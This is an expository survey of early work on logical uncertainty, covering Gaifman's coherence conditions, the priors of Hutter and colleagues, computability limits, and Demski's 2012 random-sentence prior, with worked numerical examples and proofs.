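# Early proposals for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, 1964–2014: Gaifman, Hutter and colleagues, Demski, and Christiano

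## Probabilities for mathematical sentences: Gaifman's 1964 framework

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from things one already accepts, rather than about outside facts. For example, the definition of π determines its 10^100th decimal digit, but someone can know the definition and be able to do arithmetic and still not know the digit. *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) opens with this digit. Nobody has the computing power to find it in a reasonable time, and most people would give each value from 0 to 9 a probability of about 1/10, even though the digit is not random.

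The 1/10 is a degree of belief. A person who holds it would consider ten cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the digit is 7. It cannot be a frequency, because the digit has one value and there is no trial to repeat. Mathematicians reason this way fairly often. For example, Yuan notes that the prime number theorem suggests a probability of about 1/ln N that a very large number N is prime, if nobody has yet tried to divide it by anything. But the usual rules of probability do not specify where such probabilities should come from and, read strictly, forbid them.

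Four proposals for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements predate the work that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, did on the problem in 2015 and 2016. Each addresses a different part of the problem. In 1964, the logician Haim Gaifman defined what it means for the sentences of a formal language to have probabilities. In *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012), Hutter, Ng and colleagues looked for initial probabilities from which general laws can be learned. That same year, Abram Demski wanted ones that a program can approximate. In a 2014 report, Paul Christiano sought a way to assign sensible probabilities with limited computation.

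Gaifman had been a research assistant to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap and took a doctorate under the logician Alfred Tarski, according to Columbia University's *Haim Gaifman*. Carnap had begun the programme of assigning probabilities to formal sentences, but he used a small fragment of a language that had names, a few simple properties and no way to write "for every". Gaifman (1964), in *Concerning measures in first order calculi*, used full first-order logic and dropped Carnap's restrictive symmetry assumptions. Reasoning from experience motivated the work, which was later applied to the digits of π.

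### Sentences, proofs and models

A first-order language has names for objects, symbols for functions and properties, the connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if … then), and the quantifiers ∀x (for every x) and ∃x (there exists an x). A sentence is true or false once we fix what its symbols stand for. A theory is a set of sentences used as axioms. The main example here is Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. A proof is a finite list of lines, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule, so a program can check it. A theorem is a sentence that has a proof.

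A model of a theory is an interpretation of its language in which all the axioms are true. By Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem, a sentence is a theorem exactly when it is true in every model. A sentence that is true in some models and false in others is open, meaning that it can be neither proved nor refuted from the axioms. Peano arithmetic has many open sentences. Gödel also showed that one of them is the sentence stating that Peano arithmetic is consistent.

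### Coherence

Fix a theory T, and let P give every sentence of the language a number between 0 and 1. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, call P coherent with respect to T if it obeys two axioms:

1. If φ is a theorem of T, then P(φ) = 1.
2. If ¬(φ ∧ ψ) is a theorem of T, so that φ and ψ exclude each other, then P(φ ∨ ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ).

The other familiar rules follow quickly. Since φ and ¬φ exclude each other, the second axiom gives P(φ ∨ ¬φ) = P(φ) + P(¬φ). The sentence φ ∨ ¬φ is a theorem, so the left side is 1, and

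P(¬φ) = 1 − P(φ).

Now suppose that φ implies ψ, meaning that φ → ψ is a theorem. Then φ and ¬ψ exclude each other, so P(φ ∨ ¬ψ) = P(φ) + P(¬ψ) = P(φ) + 1 − P(ψ). No probability exceeds 1, hence

P(φ) ≤ P(ψ).

Two sentences that imply each other therefore have the same probability. The usual defence of the axioms, which goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, is that a person whose betting prices violate them will accept some set of bets that is certain to lose money.

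Garrabrant and colleagues credit Gaifman's 1964 paper with a second description of coherence, which uses the complete consistent theories that extend T. A complete theory contains either φ or ¬φ for every sentence φ, so each of these theories is one way of settling what T leaves open. If a total weight of 1 is spread over them, P(φ) is the weight of those that contain φ. This P is coherent because a theorem of T belongs to all of them, and so has probability 1, while two sentences that exclude each other never belong to the same one, so their weights add.

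Every coherent probability also arises in this way, though this is less obvious. *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”*, an online commentary on a draft paper, presents the argument as a procedure for building a theory at random. The procedure goes through a list of all the sentences of the language. When it reaches a sentence φ that the earlier choices leave open, it adds φ with probability P(φ ∧ C)/P(C), where C is the conjunction of those choices, and otherwise adds ¬φ.

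Suppose the list starts with two open sentences A and B, where P(A) = 0.6, and B has conditional probability 0.5 given A and 0.2 given ¬A. Then B enters the theory with probability 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.38, which equals P(B) by the second axiom. The same holds for every sentence φ on the list. Its conditional probability, averaged over the random choices, stays at P(φ), and it becomes 1 or 0 once φ is settled, so φ ends up in the finished theory with probability P(φ). The theory is consistent because the recipe never adds anything of conditional probability 0, and whatever contradicts T has probability 0.

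The draft paper used different axioms: P(φ) = P(φ ∧ ψ) + P(φ ∧ ¬ψ), with probability 1 for tautologies and 0 for contradictions. Readers of the walkthrough could not derive from these that φ ∧ ψ and ψ ∧ φ have equal probability, and the walkthrough's author came to doubt that the axioms were sufficient. The equality follows immediately from the two axioms given earlier, since each conjunction implies the other.

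When there are infinitely many theories, each single theory can have weight 0 even though sets of them have positive weight. For example, endless tosses of a fair coin have uncountably many possible records, each with weight 0, and only sets of records have positive weight. Working in higher-order logic, where quantifiers can also range over functions and properties, Hutter and colleagues prove that if the language has countably many symbols, each coherent probability matches exactly one probability measure on models. So one can read P(φ) as the chance that φ is true in a randomly drawn model. Yuan explains that for Peano arithmetic, the remaining uncertainty is about which of its models is the true natural numbers.

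### The Gaifman condition

The two axioms tie a universal sentence to its instances in one direction only. "φ holds of everything" implies φ(0) ∧ … ∧ φ(n) for each n, so it cannot be more probable than any of these conjunctions. As n grows the conjunctions become stronger and their probabilities fall or stay level, so they approach a limit. The Gaifman condition puts the universal sentence exactly at that limit:

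P(∀x φ(x)) = lim P(φ(0) ∧ φ(1) ∧ … ∧ φ(n)) as n → ∞.

Equivalently, P(∃x φ(x)) is the limit of P(φ(0) ∨ … ∨ φ(n)). The requirement dates from Gaifman's earliest work on the subject. Dana Scott and Peter Krauss, who extended that work in 1966, named the requirement after him.

Gaifman and Snir (1982), in *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness*, build the condition into the definition of a probability. Their language is that of arithmetic plus finitely many symbols for empirical matters, such as Heads(n) for "toss number n comes up heads". Its objects are the whole numbers, each of which has a name. (Gaifman's 1964 version allowed any set of objects, again each with a name.) In this setting, the values of P on sentences without quantifiers determine its values on all other sentences.

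For example, with a fair coin, any particular pattern of k tosses has probability (1/2)^k, so the probability that every toss comes up heads is the limit of (1/2)^n, which is 0. "After every toss there is a later heads" has two layers of quantifiers, so computing its probability takes two limits. For a given toss m, the chance of at least one heads in the next n tosses is 1 − (1/2)^n, which tends to 1. Any finite number of sentences with probability 1 are jointly true with probability 1, so the limit over m is also 1. Gaifman and Snir's proof works the same way, one block of quantifiers at a time.

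The extension is therefore unique if it exists, but it does not always exist. If the empirical symbols are all predicates like Heads, any assignment to the quantifier-free sentences that obeys the coherence axioms extends to the whole language. If there is an empirical function symbol f, Gaifman and Snir show that a further condition is necessary and sufficient: for each n, the probability that f(n) is one of 0, …, k must tend to 1 as k grows. Without this condition, one could give "f(0) = j" probability 0 for every number j. The mistake would not show up in any finite set of quantifier-free sentences, even though it is a logical truth that f(0) equals something.

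The arithmetical symbols mean the same thing in every model that Gaifman and Snir allow, so a sentence of pure arithmetic has probability 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, whether or not a proof exists. Only sentences about things like coin tosses can have probabilities between 0 and 1.

### Objects without names

If some objects may lack names, probabilities can be coherent and still violate the Gaifman condition. Hutter and colleagues show this with a small language containing the name 0, a symbol S for "the next number", and one property B. In the first model, the objects are 0, 1, 2, … and B holds of all of them. The second model adds a separate chain of objects that runs endlessly in both directions, each the successor of the one before. In this model, B holds of everything except one object c in the extra chain. The only names are 0, S(0), S(S(0)) and so on, which refer only to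 the ordinary numbers, so c has no name.

Hutter and colleagues put all the weight on the second model, which gives every instance of B probability 1 and the universal sentence probability 0. Put weight 1/2 on each model instead. Every instance B(0), B(1), … is true in both and has probability 1, as does any finite conjunction of instances. But ∀x B(x) is true only in the first model, so it has probability 1/2, where the Gaifman condition would demand 1. The assignment is coherent all the same, since it is a weighted mixture of two complete consistent theories. Checking instances makes no difference to it:

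P(∀x B(x) | B(0) ∧ … ∧ B(n)) = P(∀x B(x)) / P(B(0) ∧ … ∧ B(n)) = (1/2) / 1 = 1/2.

This holds for every n. Each check only confirms something the reasoner was already certain of, so the reasoner's probability stays at 1/2 forever. This is why Hutter and colleagues wanted the condition to hold for a prior that learns general laws from instances.

Arithmetic also has such cases without any added property. If all possible proofs are numbered, let φ(x) be "x is not the number of a proof of 0 = 1 from the Peano axioms". Each instance is a theorem, because it can be verified by decoding the number and checking the result. The universal sentence states that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which those axioms neither prove nor refute. A coherent probability can therefore assign 1 to every instance and 1/2 to the universal sentence. In the models where the universal sentence is false, the object that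 meets the definition of a proof of 0 = 1 is again one that no numeral names.

In the first-order case, a separating model is one in which every true "there exists" claim has an example that the language can name. Hutter and colleagues prove that a coherent probability satisfies the Gaifman condition exactly when it gives total weight 0 to the models that are not separating. The condition therefore depends on what the language can name as well as on what exists. If the language gains an operator meaning "the one object such that", it can name c as "the one object that lacks B". The universal sentence then has an instance with probability 1/2, which closes the gap. Hutter and colleagues saw this as a nuisance and left the operator out of their logic. With it, even someone who cares only about the ordinary numbers would have to consider names for the extra ones.

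### Logical omniscience

None of this helps with the 10^100th digit of π. The first axiom gives probability 1 to every theorem, however long its shortest proof. When a program halts with output d, the step-by-step record of its run supplies a proof in Peano arithmetic that it did so. A program that computes the 10^100th digit of π eventually halts, so the statement giving the digit's correct value is a theorem. If the digit is 7, every coherent P gives "the digit is 7" probability 1 and the nine alternatives probability 0. Assigning 1/10 to each digit is therefore incoherent, even though the probabilities add up to 1. Nonstandard models don't change this, because a theorem is true in all of them.

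This assumption, that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, is called logical omniscience. *Computable Bayesian Epistemology* lists it among the reasons many philosophers find the Bayesian picture too idealised for real people. The statistician Leonard Savage had noticed that a person who must bet on a remote digit of π would have to compute it to comply with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize. The philosopher Ian Hacking replied that the problem is entirely general. Gaifman (2004) returned to the problem in *Reasoning with limited resources and assigning probabilities to arithmetical statements*, treating it as a question about limited deductive capacity.

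The betting defence of coherence has the same difficulty, because under it any loss that follows from arithmetic counts as certain. A bookmaker who has computed the digit can take money from someone who prices a bet on each of the ten possible values at ten cents, but that person has no way to foresee the loss. Yuan judges the requirement much too strong for a reasoner who is not logically omniscient.

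No program can meet it either. Suppose a program could estimate some coherent P over Peano arithmetic to within 1/4 for any sentence. Write a second program, q, that computes this estimate for the sentence "q outputs 1" (a standard trick lets a program refer to its own text), then outputs 0 if the estimate is above 1/2 and 1 otherwise. If q outputs 0, Peano arithmetic disproves "q outputs 1", so the sentence has probability 0 and the estimate was at most 1/4, which means q should have output 1. If q outputs 1, the sentence is provable, so it has probability 1 and the estimate was at least 3/4, which means q should have output 0. Both cases are impossible, so the estimating program cannot exist. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a coherent probability as the state of knowledge a reasoner could reach after thinking forever.

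A program can still approach some coherent probabilities by stages. A computable approximation of P is a program that takes a sentence φ and a stage number n and outputs a fraction Mₙ(φ) between 0 and 1, such that for every φ

lim Mₙ(φ) = P(φ) as n → ∞.

Demski's 2012 proposal aims at this target. The definition doesn't limit how long the estimates take to come close, and there is no way to tell from an estimate how far off it still is. As Garrabrant and colleagues point out, a program can satisfy the definition by outputting arbitrary numbers for a sentence until it finds a proof or a refutation, then switching to 1 or 0. For example, it could assign probability 0.97 to the wrong value for a digit of π until it finished calculating that digit.

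## Choosing a prior that can learn general laws: Hutter, Lloyd, Ng and Uther

The Gaifman condition rules out some coherent probabilities, but infinitely many remain, and under many of them a reasoner still never learns a general law. Hutter and colleagues were interested in designing reasoning software that stores a set of sentences, each with some probability of being true, and must assign a probability to a sentence outside the set. They wanted the new probability to agree with the stored ones, and the method to reduce to ordinary deduction when those are all 0 or 1. They also wanted the system to learn by conditioning, which means replacing P(φ) with P(φ | E) after observing E. After observing enough confirming instances of a universal sentence, the system should become nearly certain that the sentence is true.

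Hutter, Lloyd, Ng and Uther worked in higher-order logic, where functions can take other functions as inputs and one axiom can state the principle of induction. A universal sentence can also be written as an equation, because "φ holds of everything" means that φ equals the function whose value is always "true". Most of their results need only compactness, the property that a set of sentences has a model whenever every finite part of it has one. First-order logic is also compact, so first-order examples can show how these results work.

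### The Cournot condition

A sentence with prior probability 0 keeps it whatever the evidence, because P(φ ∧ E) cannot exceed P(φ). Gaifman and Snir described giving probability 0 to a consistent sentence as a kind of dogmatism. Hutter and colleagues connected the idea to Antoine Augustin Cournot, a nineteenth-century mathematician, and his principle that an event of probability zero, singled out in advance, will not happen. It follows that anything possible should have positive probability. They considered two versions of this requirement:

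- The strong Cournot condition: P(φ) > 0 for every satisfiable sentence φ, meaning every sentence that has a model.
- The Cournot condition: P(φ) > 0 for every sentence φ that has a separating model.

The strong condition can clash with the Gaifman condition. Take a first-order language with one name, a, one property, B, and no function symbols. The sentence "B(a), and something is not B" is true in a model with two objects, where a has B and the other object, which has no name, lacks it. The strong condition therefore requires a positive probability. But the sentence is equivalent to ∃x (B(a) ∧ ¬B(x)), whose only nameable instance is a contradiction, so the Gaifman condition gives

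P(∃x (B(a) ∧ ¬B(x))) = P(B(a) ∧ ¬B(a)) = 0.

No probability on this language satisfies both the Gaifman condition and the strong Cournot condition. Example 43 in the paper by Hutter and colleagues gives a weaker result for a wider class of languages, those with a non-separating model. It defines a prior that puts weight 1/2 on such a model and spreads the other half over models of all the satisfiable sentences. This prior satisfies the strong Cournot condition and violates the Gaifman condition, but a different prior might satisfy both.

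Some languages do have a prior that satisfies both the Gaifman condition and the stronger Cournot condition. If a first-order language has infinitely many spare names, any satisfiable sentence has a model in which the names the sentence doesn't use label every object. Such a model is separating, so the two Cournot conditions coincide. But in arithmetic the extra names could refer to nonstandard numbers, a drawback that the operator "the one object such that" also had. Hutter and colleagues kept the Gaifman condition and used the weaker Cournot condition.

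### Which priors can confirm every law

Let t₁, t₂, … be a list of everything the language can name. Let U be the universal sentence ∀x φ(x), and let Cₙ be φ(t₁) ∧ … ∧ φ(tₙ), which says that the first n instances hold. A prior P can confirm U if P(U | Cₙ) tends to 1 as n grows. Hutter and colleagues prove in Theorem 27 that, for a language with countably many symbols, P can confirm every universal sentence that has a separating model if and only if P satisfies both the Gaifman and the Cournot conditions.

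The proof begins with a single sentence. Since U implies Cₙ,

P(U | Cₙ) = P(U) / P(Cₙ).

The denominator falls towards a limit c ≥ P(U). If P(U) is positive, the ratio tends to P(U)/c, which is 1 only if c = P(U). If P(U) is 0, the ratio is 0 or undefined. So P can confirm U exactly when P(U) > 0 and P(Cₙ) tends to P(U).

One direction of the theorem now follows, because the Cournot condition makes P(U) positive whenever U has a separating model, and the Gaifman condition makes P(Cₙ) tend to P(U).

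For the other direction, suppose P can confirm every universal sentence that has a separating model. Any sentence ψ is equivalent to the universal sentence ∀x (ψ ∧ x = x). If ψ has a separating model, P can confirm this universal sentence, so P(ψ) > 0, as the Cournot condition requires.

It remains to show that P(Cₙ) tends to P(U) for every U. The single-sentence result covers any U that has a separating model. Otherwise, U is false in every separating model. Let M be one of these models. Some object in M does not satisfy φ, and because M is separating, the language has a name t for such an object. Let χ be the sentence ¬φ(t), which is true in M and incompatible with U.

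Now consider ∀x (φ(x) ∨ χ), which is equivalent to U ∨ χ. It is true in M, so it has a separating model, and the result already proved gives

P(U ∨ χ) = lim P(Cₙ ∨ χ) as n → ∞.

The left side equals P(U) + P(χ), because U and χ exclude each other. Once n is large enough for t to be among t₁, …, tₙ, the conjunction Cₙ includes φ(t) and therefore excludes χ, so P(Cₙ ∨ χ) = P(Cₙ) + P(χ). Subtracting P(χ) from both sides gives P(U) = lim P(Cₙ), the Gaifman condition.

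For a numerical example, let φ(n) be "raven number n is black". Put prior weight 1/2 on the hypothesis that all ravens are black, and 1/2 on the hypothesis that an independent fair coin settles each raven's colour. The coins give probability 0 to an endless run of black ravens, so P(U) = 1/2. The first n ravens are all black with probability 1/2 + (1/2) × 2⁻ⁿ, and therefore

P(U | Cₙ) = (1/2) / (1/2 + (1/2) × 2⁻ⁿ) = 1 / (1 + 2⁻ⁿ).

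This is 0.667 after one black raven, 0.970 after five and 0.999 after ten.

With the coins alone, the posterior probability that all ravens are black stays at 0 however many black ravens appear, and the probability that the next raven is black stays at 1/2. Such a prior looks neutral because it gives every pattern of n colours the same probability. Hutter and colleagues found the same problem when they spread probability evenly over sentences without quantifiers, and concluded that anyone constructing a prior has to take quantified sentences into account from the start. This holds even for someone who only wants to predict the next raven.

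### A prior that covers all the laws

The half-and-half prior can confirm that all ravens are black, but it gives probability 0 to "exactly the even-numbered ravens are black", so it can never learn that law. Theorem 40 of Hutter and colleagues shows that a single prior can cover every such law. A countable language has countably many sentences, so list those that have a separating model as χ₁, χ₂, χ₃ and so on. For each χᵢ, choose one separating model in which it is true, and give that model the weight

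1/(i(i + 1)) = 1/i − 1/(i + 1).

The weights 1/2, 1/6, 1/12, … add up to 1 because each weight 1/(i(i + 1)) equals 1/i − 1/(i + 1), so all the terms after the first 1 cancel. A model chosen more than once gets the sum of its weights. P(φ) is the total weight of the chosen models in which φ is true. P is coherent because it is a weighted mixture of models. It satisfies the Cournot condition because P(χᵢ) is at least 1/(i(i + 1)), and the Gaifman condition because all the weight is on separating models.

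Hutter and colleagues show that every prior satisfying both conditions is a mixture, with positive weights, of Gaifman probabilities P₁, P₂, …, where Pᵢ assigns probability 1 to χᵢ. They can therefore build such priors without choosing a full model for each sentence.

The theorem guarantees what happens in the limit but not how soon. Suppose that χ₁ is "some raven is not black", and that the first non-black raven in the model chosen for it is number 1,000,000. This model has weight 1/2 and agrees with "all ravens are black" on every earlier raven. The posterior for the law therefore cannot exceed 1/2 until someone checks raven number 1,000,000. Ordering the sentences differently or choosing a different model would give a different prior that satisfies the same two conditions. Hutter and colleagues describe these priors as good "at least asymptotically".

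### From a few probabilities to all of them

The original question began with probabilities for some sentences, and those seldom determine the rest. If all that is known is P(A) = 0.9 and P(B) = 0.8, coherence allows P(A ∧ B) to be anything from 0.7 to 0.8. Hutter and colleagues choose the extension that departs least from a prior ξ, such as the one from Theorem 40. They measure the departure by relative entropy. For the first n sentences in a list, let ψ range over the 2ⁿ ways of making each of them true or false. The relative entropy of P with respect to ξ is the limit, as n grows, of

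Σ P(ψ) log (P(ψ) / ξ(ψ)).

It is 0 when P equals ξ and positive otherwise. If ξ treats A and B as independent fair coins, the minimum is at P(A ∧ B) = 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

The minimum has a simple form. If the given probabilities concern k sentences, there are 2ᵏ combinations ψ of truth values for them. The new probability changes the weights of these combinations but keeps the prior's conditional probabilities within each one:

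P(φ) = Σ P(ψ) × ξ(φ | ψ),

where the sum leaves out combinations to which ξ gives probability 0. This works because the relative entropy splits into a part that compares the weights of the combinations and a part that compares probabilities within them. The given numbers constrain only the first part, and the second is smallest, at 0, when nothing within a combination changes.

Under the half-and-half raven prior, P(φ(1)) = 0.75. Suppose a fairly reliable witness leads us to raise this to 0.9. The prior probability of the law is 2/3 given that the first raven is black and 0 given that it is not, so the new probability of the law is 0.9 × 2/3 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.6, up from 0.5. The probability that the second raven is black rises from 0.75 to 0.9 × 5/6 + 0.1 × 1/2 = 0.8, although the witness said nothing about it.

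If all the given sentences have probability 1, the rule reduces to conditioning the prior on their conjunction, so anything that follows from them gets probability 1. If the prior satisfies the Gaifman condition, so does the extension. However, the given probabilities must be consistent. For example, no coherent extension exists if P(A) = 0.7 and P(A ∧ B) = 0.8.

### What a computable prior has to give up

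Hutter and colleagues acknowledged that no program can carry out their construction, since no program can decide which sentences have separating models. They left finding workable approximations as an open problem. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) make computability their first requirement for a method of reasoning about logic. They note that the 2012 proposal fails this requirement, and that no program can even approach its probabilities in the limit. For this they cite a result that Will Sawin and Abram Demski wrote up in July 2013 after a MIRI workshop. MIRI released their report in December 2014.

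The result concerns Π1 and Π2 sentences of arithmetic. A Π1 sentence has the form "for all n, R(n)", where a program can check R(n) for any given n, as in "every even number above 2 is a sum of two primes". A Π2 sentence has the form "for all n there is an m such that R(n, m)", as in "this program halts on every input". According to the abstract in MIRI's *New report*, if a reasoner satisfies some plausible coherence properties and its probabilities for true Π1 sentences converge to 1 as it sees more examples, then it must give some short true Π2 sentences arbitrarily low limiting probabilities.

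Three assumptions are enough to prove a version of this:

1. P has a computable approximation, with estimates Mₙ(φ) that converge to P(φ).
2. P is coherent with respect to Peano arithmetic.
3. P(φ) = 1 for every true Π1 sentence φ.

If a sentence of the form "there is an m such that for all n, R(m, n)" is true, then "for all n, R(m, n)" is true for some particular number m. This is a true Π1 sentence, so by the third assumption it has probability 1. It implies the original sentence, which therefore also has probability 1. Every false Π2 sentence has probability 0, because its negation is equivalent to a true sentence of this form.

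Now choose any small ε > 0, and let G be a sentence that refers to its own text and states:

"For every n there is an m > n such that Mₘ(G) < ε."

G is a Π2 sentence, because running the program checks whether Mₘ(G) < ε. If G were false, then from some stage on every estimate would be at least ε, and so would the limit P(G). But a false Π2 sentence has probability 0, so G must be true. Its estimates therefore fall below ε infinitely often, and since they converge, P(G) is at most ε. Making ε smaller lengthens G very little, because G only has to contain the program's text and a description of ε.

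A small change to G brings its probability down to 0. Let G state instead that for every n ≥ 1 there is an m > n with Mₘ(G) < 1/n. If this were false, then after some stage n the estimates would never fall below 1/n, and the same contradiction would follow. The new G is therefore true, and its estimates come arbitrarily close to 0 at arbitrarily late stages, so their limit must be 0. This violates the Cournot condition, because G is true of the ordinary whole numbers, which form a separating model.

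The third assumption follows from the Gaifman condition. Each instance of a true Π1 sentence is a theorem of Peano arithmetic and has probability 1, so the condition gives the universal sentence probability 1 as well.

Theorem 40 avoids the contradiction because it is only an existence result and does not include the first assumption. When its prior is conditioned on the few basic axioms for 0, "the next number", addition and multiplication, all the names refer to ordinary whole numbers. In a separating model, any true "there exists" claim must have one of these numbers as an example. It follows, one quantifier at a time, that every arithmetical sentence is true in the model exactly when it is true of the whole numbers. The conditioned prior therefore gives probability 1 to every true arithmetical sentence, including every true Π2 sentence. It meets the second and third assumptions, so it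 cannot meet the first. The original prior has no computable approximation either, because dividing its estimates would give one for the conditioned prior.

Thirty years earlier, Gaifman and Snir had found a related trade-off between dogmatism and complexity. One consistent sentence of their language states, in effect, that for every n, toss n comes up heads exactly when arithmetical sentence n is true. If a formula of arithmetic could define a prior that gave this sentence positive probability, it would also be possible to define arithmetical truth within arithmetic, because conditional on the sentence, the probability of heads on toss n would be 1 if arithmetical sentence n is true and 0 if it is false. Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic can define arithmetical truth, so every definable prior gives the sentence probability 0. Gaifman and Snir also show that one can always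 make a definable prior less dogmatic by making it more complex. They assign probability 1 to all arithmetical truths, whereas the argument about G applies to a program that is still uncertain about arithmetic.

Countable additivity, the rule that probabilities add up over infinitely many mutually exclusive events as well as finitely many, doesn't require a reasoner to become certain of true Π1 sentences. In a countable language, the measure on models that matches a coherent probability is always countably additive, whether or not the probability satisfies the Gaifman condition. A later theorem in *Computable Bayesian Epistemology* rules out computable probabilities that are only finitely additive on a broad class of spaces. The paper concludes that countable additivity is the right norm for bounded agents, but this doesn't favour the Gaifman condition.

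Later work on computable priors also shows that the first assumption, convergence, does not always hold. *All Mathematicians are Trollable* considers a reasoner who starts from a computable prior and updates on theorems as other people prove them. Learning that A implies B rules out the case where A is true and B is false, which tends to lower the probability of A and raise that of B. Someone who chooses which implications to prove can therefore move a sentence's probability as far up or down as they like.

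*An Untrollable Mathematician* gives a prior that avoids this manipulation by treating truths as if they arrived through random sampling of sentences. Because an unsettled sentence or its negation might come next, the sentence's probability stays at least a fixed distance from both 0 and 1. The probabilities also converge, even for sentences that nobody ever settles. The same bound keeps the probability of a true Π1 sentence with no proof from approaching 1, so the third assumption fails. Garrabrant and colleagues likewise want a reasoner to avoid extreme probabilities for sentences that have neither a proof nor a disproof. If Peano arithmetic is such a reasoner's only source of proofs, the reasoner never becomes certain that Peano arithmetic is consistent, however many numbers it checks without finding a proof of 0 = 1.

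## Building a prior from random sentences: Demski's 2012 proposal

Abram Demski wanted a prior that a program can approach in stages, unlike the prior of Hutter and colleagues. *Logical Prior Probability* (2012) starts from the universal prior of algorithmic probability, which applies to strings of bits. Suppose a computer that can run any program is given random bits as its program. The universal prior of a string is the chance that the output begins with that string. A given program of k bits comes up with probability 2⁻ᵏ, so strings with short programs get most of the probability. Up to a constant factor, the universal prior gives every string at least as much probability as any computable distribution does, which makes it a very general tool for prediction.

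To use the universal prior for logic, one could number all sentences, let bit n be 1 if sentence n is true, and update on the bits of the accepted sentences. Demski saw two problems with this. First, the prior does not connect the bit for A with the bit for ¬A or with the bits for the consequences of A, so ¬A still has positive probability after an update on A. Second, the programs print their bits in order, whereas a proof search may settle sentence 40 before sentence 7, and may never settle sentence 7.

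The second problem can be partly solved by letting programs print pairs such as (40, 1), meaning "bit 40 is 1", in any order. A program might then print (40, 1) and later (40, 0), and Demski compared three ways of handling the conflict: keep the earlier pair, discard the whole program, or keep the latest pair. Each rule covers everything the previous one does, but no program can approximate the prior that the last rule produces. None of the three rules would make the bits follow logic, so Demski turned to drawing sentences directly.

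### A random theory

A simple grammar produces the sentences by choosing each symbol with a fixed probability. The language has infinitely many numbered symbols, and the grammar writes their numbers digit by digit, with a chance of 1/11 for each digit and 1/11 for stopping. Longer sentences need more choices and are therefore less likely. Let μ(φ) be the chance that a single draw gives φ, which is positive for every sentence. The procedure is:

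1. Draw a sentence at random according to μ.
2. Discard it if it contradicts the sentences kept so far. Otherwise keep it.
3. Repeat forever.

P(φ) is the probability that the procedure ever keeps φ. If no other sentence affected φ, this would be μ(φ) / (μ(φ) + μ(¬φ)), or 1/2 if the grammar makes φ and ¬φ equally likely. Other sentences usually matter, because keeping one can rule out φ or ¬φ.

P is coherent because the kept sentences form a complete consistent theory with probability 1, and any probability distribution over such theories is coherent. Since the kept sentences are always consistent, they cannot contradict both φ and ¬φ. Each draw therefore settles φ with a probability of at least the smaller of μ(φ) and μ(¬φ), so φ is eventually settled with probability 1. Demski instead proves coherence by checking the rules one at a time. For example, a theorem never contradicts a consistent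 list, so the procedure keeps it as soon as it is drawn. If the list contains A ∨ B, it can never contain both ¬A and ¬B, so A or B eventually joins it.

Any consistent φ may be the first sentence drawn, so P(φ) is at least μ(φ). The prior therefore satisfies the strong Cournot condition. To get a prior over Peano arithmetic, one puts the axioms on the list before the first draw.

### Approximating the prior

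No program can carry out step 2 exactly, because there is no general procedure for establishing that a list of sentences is consistent. *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* points out that the exact version needs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that reveals whether any given program ever stops.

In *prior over assertions*, a message to an online discussion group, Demski (2009) had already identified inconsistency as the extra obstacle. Estimates of the universal prior only rise, as more programs turn out to produce the string. With theories, an estimate sometimes has to fall, because a theory that has already yielded predictions can turn out to contain a contradiction. But each theory adds its weight at most once and loses it at most once, so for any N, the N shortest theories all eventually reach their final state. The total weight of the longer theories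 shrinks as N grows, so the estimates converge.

Demski's 2012 paper estimates P(A) with a Monte Carlo method, which runs a random process many times. The program starts with an empty list and a time limit t. It draws a random sentence, adds it to the list, and searches for a contradiction for time t. If it finds one, it removes the new sentence. It repeats these steps until the list contains A or ¬A, which ends the run. Then it raises t by 1 and starts again with an empty list. The estimate of P(A) is the share of runs that end with A on the list.

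Demski's printed code mistakenly stops once it has drawn A or ¬A, even if it has just removed that sentence, so it would sometimes count a refutable A as a yes. According to his explanation, the run should stop only when the list contains one of the two. If a run rejects both, the list already contains a contradiction that the search missed, and the program should abandon the run.

The method converges because missed contradictions become rare. For any small ε > 0, with probability at least 1 − ε, the exact procedure settles A within some fixed number of draws, all from some finite set of sentences. Only finitely many lists can arise from these draws, and each inconsistent one has a refutation of finite length. Once t is large enough for a run to find all those refutations, the run differs from the exact procedure with probability at most ε. The early, less reliable runs form a shrinking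 share of the total, so the estimate approaches P(A).

No one can compute in advance how large t has to be. In *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) describe convergence to a logically omniscient limit as a fairly weak constraint on beliefs at any finite time.

Demski thought the approximations might still help with the problem of logical omniscience. He quoted Gaifman's example of Marin Mersenne, who wrongly believed that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is prime. Together with Mersenne's other beliefs about multiplication and primes, this belief implies that 0 = 1. If the proof of a statement is too long to find in time t, the approximation treats the statement like one that has no proof, and the statement's probability depends on how well it fits the evidence. Demski expected the probability of a universal sentence to rise as more of its instances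 turned out true, even when an undiscovered proof would settle whether the sentence is true. He added that making this precise would require further assumptions about the approximation.

### Comparison with the universal prior

The 2009 message ended with the question of whether a prior over theories is equivalent to the universal prior. In 2012 Demski offered a conjecture on this question. If one constant stands for an infinite sequence of bits, and two function symbols mean "put a 0 in front" and "put a 1 in front", then a sentence can state that the sequence begins 0011. The probabilities of such sentences form a prior over bit strings.

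Demski conjectured that this prior is exponentially equivalent to the universal prior that throws out any program with conflicting output. A prior P exponentially dominates a prior Q if there are positive constants α and β such that, for every string x,

P(x) > α Q(x)^β.

Two priors are exponentially equivalent if each dominates the other. If β = 2, for example, a string with Q(x) = 2⁻²⁰ has P(x) above α × 2⁻⁴⁰, so a reasoner who starts with P needs roughly twice as much evidence to reach the same conclusion as one who starts with Q.

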